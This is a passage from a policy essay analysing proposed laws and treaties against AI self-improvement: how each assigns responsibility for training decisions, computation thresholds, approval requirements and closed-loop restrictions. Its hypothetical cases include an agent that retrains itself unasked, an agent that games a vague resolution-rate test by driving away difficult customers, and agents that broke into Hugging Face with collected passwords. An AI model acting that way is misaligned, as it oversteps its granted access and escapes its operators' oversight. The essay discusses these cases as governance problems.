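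If "on their own" applies only to objectives and controls, the bill would ban recursive self-improvement even when people direct every step. That ban might cover a lab that uses each model to help build the next. If the phrase applies to the whole list, the lab could perhaps avoid the ban by keeping an engineer involved. Khanna had shared only a summary with the broadcaster CNBC when Stan wrote about the bill in September 2026, so the bill's text may settle the point or use different words.

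A proposal can also depend on whose goal the system pursues. In June 2026 the congressman Brad Sherman proposed a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026). It called for research on controlling the ability of AI systems to develop ambition, to replicate or to start "establishing their own goals and objectives". A ban with this wording would cover very little. The agent in case 4 could retrain itself every night without breaking the ban, as long as it still pursued the manager's goal. Even the agent in case 5 would break it only if its purpose did not come from its instructions to answer customers.

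### Systems that people wrote and systems that training found

One safety condition in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, is that no AI may improve other AIs. The condition covers only "found systems", meaning AI systems found through mathematical optimisation rather than coded by humans.

Whether a system was found through training or written by a person is easier to establish than who made a choice. In case 2, a person wrote the entropy formula and training produced the assistant's weights, so only the assistant is a found system. The condition would still allow an ordinary training program to improve models, because people wrote that too. In case 3, however, a found system writes the examples that improve it. The condition seems to forbid this, at least if the retrained version counts as another AI, even though engineers asked for the examples, wrote the test and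 started the training.

ControlAI argued that its definition leaves most innocuous software alone. In an online discussion of the plan, a reader replied that the definition covers nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, because such systems run on weights that optimisation found. Both are right, since most software is not AI. The reader's objection is weakened by the plan's scope, which restricts only the use of systems found by optimisation to improve AI. But companies now routinely use them for this purpose. Airbnb, for example, used a language model to screen its training notes. Another reader thought the condition would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful.

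Code that a model writes doesn't fit either category, because it is neither found by optimisation nor written by a human. One agent in PostTrainBench, for example, wrote a filter of more than 70 function names to select its training data. If such code counts as ordinary code, a system found by optimisation could write all the tools for improving AI, and those tools would be exempt from the ban.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that by September 2026 ControlAI was also working with legislators outside Britain on bans similar to a British proposal. These would prohibit developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban doesn't require anyone to decide how the system came about.

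### Wording that needs no attribution

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop progress towards superintelligence, proposes limits based on computation instead in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which no government has to follow. Under *Article IV*, states would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs of more than 10²³ on a model that had already had its main training. They would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to a new international agency before starting them. Smaller runs would need no approval.

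The definition of a training run in *Article II* covers any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters using gradients or other search or learning methods. It includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training", so it applies whether a person, a rule or the model picked the examples. If a developer exceeded the limits without authorisation, the treaty would presume that the aim was superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer was trying to do.

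All five versions of the shop's assistant would be far below these limits, so case 5 would be as lawful as case 1. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. If the assistant has 7 billion weights and each of the 500 transcripts has 1,000 tokens, one update takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁵), or about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The shop could run this update every week for about 9,000 years before the total reached 10²².

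Anyone who counts computation also has to decide where one run ends and the next begins. Suppose a company trains an existing model 20 times and uses 9 × 10²¹ operations each time. It would not have to report any single run, but together the runs use 1.8 × 10²³ operations, more than the treaty allows for one run on an existing model. The definition doesn't settle whether they count as 20 runs or as one run with pauses.

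Bernie Sanders, a US senator, and the congressman Greg Casar would ban AI systems for what they can do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September 2026, describes a ban on any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks. It doesn't matter who would do the modifying. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the text introduced later that month counts a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

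Press reports differ on how the bill treats self-modification. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", one of which is the capacity to modify their own functions. Stan reports that the bill's official summary lists this ability as a warning sign. If the ability is grounds for a ban, the agents in cases 4 and 5 might be illegal as soon as they had access to training tools, whereas if it is a warning sign, the shop could expect only closer scrutiny.

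Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse unless someone reintroduces it.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's limit, until a new federal department had set rules. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, sets the threshold for "advanced" systems at 10²⁶, according to a summary by Congress Docket. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the paper that sets out MIRI's proposed treaty, reports that DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations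 to train. Training the same model under the treaty would break it, but would fall below the thresholds in both bills.

Two other proposals also avoid attribution. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the two were among those who signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Regulators would have to decide what counts as "much stronger" and what counts as help, but not whether the model or its engineers were directing the work.

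### Three readings of one ban

If a law stated only that no AI system may choose its own training data or updates, its effect would depend on whether a court attributed those choices to the system or to its designers.

| Case | If designers make every choice that their rules produce | If the system makes every choice that its own state determines | If each decision can have a different author |
|---|---|---|---|
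| 1. Engineer picks | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Entropy rule | Allowed | Banned | Allowed, unless the law reserves the choice of each example to people |
| 3. Model writes examples | Allowed | Banned | Allowed, unless the law reserves the content of examples to people |
| 4. Agent told to raise the resolution rate | Allowed | Banned | Banned if the law reserves the decision to train or the choice of data |
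| 5. Agent starts training unasked | Allowed, because people wrote the procedure that produced the agent | Banned | Banned if the law reserves the decision to train |

If every choice that designers' rules produce counts as the designers' own, the ban prohibits nothing. A court could instead attribute to designers only the results of rules they wrote for selecting data or starting updates. That would make case 5 illegal, since no such rule covered the agent's retraining. But the shop could add one line to the agent's instructions: "Retrain yourself whenever this would improve your answers." The agent might go on training on the same data, but its choices would now legally be the shop's, and the ban would no longer apply.

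If every choice that a system's state determines counts as the system's choice, the ban covers many ordinary products. A spam filter that asks users about the messages it is least sure of would be illegal. So would a film recommender that trains on clicks, because its recommendations determine which films people can click on. JD.com would have to stop its fraud-detection system from retraining automatically, even as fraudsters changed their methods. Legislators would probably exempt familiar products, and the ban's scope would then depend on the list of exemptions.

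If different parties can make different decisions, the law has to specify which decisions people must make. The five decisions in a learning loop are a good starting point, but they leave out whether to train at all. A ban would need to include that decision because it is the main difference between case 5 and the first three cases.

A law that reserved every decision to people would permit little besides case 1. A law that reserved only the definition of success would permit all the systems in the earlier comparison of mixed cases, including agents free to choose almost any method of training. A more sensible list might include the decision to train, the objective, and the tests a new version must pass. These decisions constrain the rest, and they come up rarely enough for people to think about them. But at Cursor's pace, somebody would have to approve a release about five times a day, so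 people would do better to approve the standard for release in advance.

### Whom a ban binds

An AI system can't pay a fine or go to prison, so a law that "no system shall improve itself" has no practical effect until it makes some person answerable for what the system does. Courts can also enforce it only after the system has changed, and they may then have to work out who chose the change.

A law that "no person shall develop a system capable of improving itself" applies earlier. A prosecutor would have to show what the system could do, but not who chose any particular update. However, what a system can do depends on its surroundings as much as on the model. The agent in case 4 can retrain itself only because somebody connected it to the company's training tools. PostTrainBench showed that AI agents can train other models when somebody gives them the hardware. If "capable" ignored what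 a system has access to, the law might ban ordinary coding agents. If access counted, the law would in effect forbid granting it, which is something a company can control.

The Beijing red line partly concerns what a system is "able to" do. Its grammatical subject is "no AI system", but IDAIS also wanted developers to be responsible for showing that their systems would not cross the line.

Case 5 is a problem for criminal law because perhaps nobody intended the agent to retrain itself. According to Stan, Khanna's bill would punish employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. An employee who gave a support agent too much access may have done neither. Sanders and Casar would punish people who attempt to violate or circumvent their ban with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with the "corporate death penalty", which usually means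 forced dissolution. But someone who had no idea what the agent would do can hardly be said to have attempted a violation. A ban that punished only deliberate acts would also give people a reason not to check what their agents do, since an engineer who never opens the logs can truthfully deny knowing what was in them.

Civil liability is more promising. The shop is the obvious party to hold liable, because it decides what its agent can access and can easily withdraw that access. The model's developer may know much more about how often the model acts unasked, so it should probably share the liability if it concealed such a tendency or never tested for it. Holding the employee who connected the tools liable makes little sense unless someone had warned them.

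A law can respond to an AI system's conduct while placing the duty on a company. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require companies that build the most advanced models to be able to slow or stop any model that became seriously dangerous (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A developer without that ability would be in breach no matter who had chosen the model's behaviour. A similar duty in case 5 might require the shop to be able to detect the retraining, stop it and restore the previous version.

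### An illustrative clause

A ban that attributed each decision separately, and that bound people instead of systems, might read as follows:

> No person may operate an AI system that can start a lasting change to its own weights, code, objective or permissions, or train another AI system, unless a named person has first approved the change or a written range of changes that includes it. The range must state the objective, the data sources, the tests that a changed version must pass and the date approval ends. The operator must keep the tests and the approval record where the system cannot alter them. The operator is liable for any change that nobody has approved in this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

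Under this version of the ban, only people may decide whether to allow training and set its objective and tests. A rule or a model may choose the individual examples, provided that the data come from an approved source. The ban doesn't cover stored memory, so an assistant can remember a customer's name without anyone's approval.

| Case | Result under the clause | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer picks | Outside the clause, since the assistant cannot start its own training | The engineer might follow a model's advice on every pick |
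| 2. Entropy rule | Allowed if the shop writes down the range and renews it | The shop could argue that a separate scheduling program starts the training |
| 3. Model writes examples | Outside the clause if engineers start each round, otherwise treated like case 2 | The range may leave the subject of the examples to the model |
| 4. Agent told to raise the resolution rate | Banned, unless somebody has approved a range that covers retraining | The range could be very vague |
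| 5. Agent starts training unasked | Banned from the moment the agent is able to start training | The shop may not know that the agent is able to |

The weak point in case 2 is the boundary problem again. Legislators could fix it by defining the system to include all software that runs without a person's involvement, including the scheduler. Spam filters and recommenders would then need written ranges too, which would mean some paperwork for their makers but would not require them to switch the products off.

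Vague ranges are harder to prevent. In case 4, the manager could write that the objective is a higher resolution rate, the data are any company records, the test is whether the rate rises, and the approval ends in a year. That range would satisfy the clause, but an agent that drove away customers with difficult problems would pass the test. The law could let a regulator reject vague ranges, but then the regulator, not the wording of the ban, would decide how much people had to specify.

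The clause may be too harsh in case 5. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had collected passwords, and a support agent might likewise obtain access that its employer never gave it. The shop would then be operating a forbidden system without knowing it. Legislators could excuse operators who took precautions such as keeping training tools on a separate network. That seems fair, but it would turn this part of the ban into a rule against carelessness.

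Leaving out stored memory also has a drawback, because the clause would not cover the note that Mythos 5 left for its own later sessions. If the clause did cover stored memory, every chatbot that keeps notes would need a range. That might be manageable if the range could be as short as "facts that customers give about their orders", but somebody would have to check the notes against it.

The clause's biggest failure is a version of case 1. Suppose an agent decides that the assistant needs retraining, selects the data, writes the code and sends an engineer a message with a button that starts the training. The agent can't start the training itself, so the clause doesn't apply. A lab could let agents plan all of its research and still comply by having staff press the buttons.

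### Approval as a rubber stamp

Legislators could extend the clause to any change that an AI system proposes. The engineer would then have to approve the change, but might do so without looking. Critics of approval-based red lines argue that a person who only rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions would hardly slow self-improvement. At Cursor, for example, an engineer who took one minute to approve each version would lengthen the five-hour cycle by only about a third of one per cent. By comparison, if a lab needs six months to build a successor to its best model, Amodei's waiting period would lengthen that time by between a third and a half.

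This objection is worth taking seriously because approval is often in name only, as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions showed. Requiring approval could even make matters worse if it let a company blame an engineer who never had time to read the changes. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act leaves "human review" undefined, which lets each company decide how much reading is enough.

The objection is convincing if a ban is meant to slow AI development, but less so if it is meant to ensure that somebody can refuse a change. An engineer who approves 300 harmless updates has not slowed development, but could still stop the next one if its test results looked alarming. To do this, the engineer needs enough time, a record of the reasons for approval, and some protection from an employer who wants every update approved. A law could require all of these and could fine a company whose approvers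 failed to notice planted errors.

Even a proposal that counts computation may rely on approval. In MIRI's draft treaty, a planned run counts as approved if the international agency doesn't respond to the report of it within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline by sending a notice, and it may pause a run that looks dangerous. But an overworked agency could let hundreds of runs go ahead without anyone deciding to approve them. The agency would also approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, so it would have to judge how broad that set should be.

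### Restricting closed loops instead

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online essay, suggests that policy should focus on feedback. Engineers call a system closed-loop if its results feed back into what it does next, and open-loop if they don't. A lawn sprinkler on a timer is open-loop, while one that adjusts its water to soil moisture is closed-loop. The essay proposes restricting AI that can modify its behaviour without human-in-the-loop training. Its author guesses that such a moratorium would make people perhaps 20% safer.

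In case 1, an engineer comes between the assistant's results and its next update, so the loop is open unless someone counts the engineer as part of it. The loop is closed in cases 2, 4 and 5, where no person reviews the data before training. Case 3 depends on whether engineers start each round or have automated the whole procedure.

A restriction on closed loops would also cover changes that nobody chose, such as the upward drift in the shop's predictions of how long a chat would take. It would apply there because the assistant retrained on the results of its own predictions. A ban on systems that choose their own data might miss that drift.

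The essay lists several problems with the idea. Connecting two open-loop systems can create a closed loop. A language model whose weights never change may look open-loop but still alter its behaviour through its memory. A dangerous system might also seem open-loop until it is too late to control it. Legislators would therefore face the boundary problem here too.

Another problem is that many useful machines are closed-loop. A reader of the essay pointed out that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft and even advanced heating systems are closed-loop too. A moratorium that covered them would be as excessive as a ban that attributed to the system every choice determined by its own state. The reader added that control engineers already limit how far and how fast such machines may adjust themselves. A law could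 similarly cap how much a learning system's behaviour may change between human reviews, although somebody would have to decide how to measure that change.

Another reader wanted a narrower definition, under which a loop is closed only if an evaluation of the results feeds back into the system. The restriction would then not cover a chatbot that rereads its own earlier replies. It would still cover Case 2, because training scores the assistant's predictions against what happened to real customers.

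Determining whether a loop is closed is often easier than determining who chose the data, because an inspector can trace where the data go. But the proposal still requires a human in the loop, and unless the law also defined what that person has to do, a company could comply by having an engineer press a button every five hours.

### Dropping attribution or keeping it

One reason to drop attribution from a ban is that inspectors can check other things more reliably. Scher and colleagues point out that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can locate and monitor. Nobody can monitor authorship in this way, and who counts as the author can depend on where an analyst draws the boundary. Attribution also has little to do with some of the dangers. A superintelligent system that could disempower humanity would be just as dangerous if engineers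 had approved every step of its training.

But a limit on computation weakens over time, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same number of operations. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10²⁴. AI systems improving AI is the activity that worries people most, and it could weaken the limit even faster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and would therefore restrict research towards superintelligence as well as training. The restriction would apply whether people or AI systems did the research, but officials would have to judge which research was dangerous, which they could not do by counting chips.

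Capability tests have a different weakness, because someone has to decide how capable is too capable. Sanders and Casar's early summary used the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance". Some systems on sale in 2026 arguably already do that across a broad range of tasks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measured speed instead. Under it, one sign of recursive self-improvement would be a model that caused a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. A regulator could observe the speed directly, but would still have to judge whether the model had caused it.

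The best reason to keep attribution is that small systems can change themselves in ways that no limit on computation would catch. Applying the best edit in Fan and colleagues' weight-editing experiment took almost no computation, though finding and testing it took more. An agent that made such an edit to itself in a live product, without being told to, would be well below MIRI's limits and perhaps nowhere near superintelligence. People would still want to know, because a later, more capable version might do the same.

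Attribution also allows a law to be less restrictive. MIRI's treaty would treat a hospital's carefully supervised training run like any other run of the same size, unless the treaty's governing council voted for an exception. A law that depended on who made the important decisions could allow more to developers who leave those decisions to people, which would give other developers a reason to do the same.

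A law could base its prohibitions on computation and capability, and use attribution to decide what a company must report. If the shop found that its agent had started training unasked, it would have to stop the agent, keep the logs and notify a regulator. According to Stan, Sanders and Casar's bill similarly treats self-modification as a warning sign. Reporting would depend on companies looking for such events and admitting to them, so the regulator would need the power to inspect logs itself. A mistaken attribution would do less harm than under a ban with prison sentences, where it could send an engineer to jail. If an investigator later found that a forgotten schedule had started the training, the shop would have filed an unnecessary report and perhaps lost its agent for a few days.
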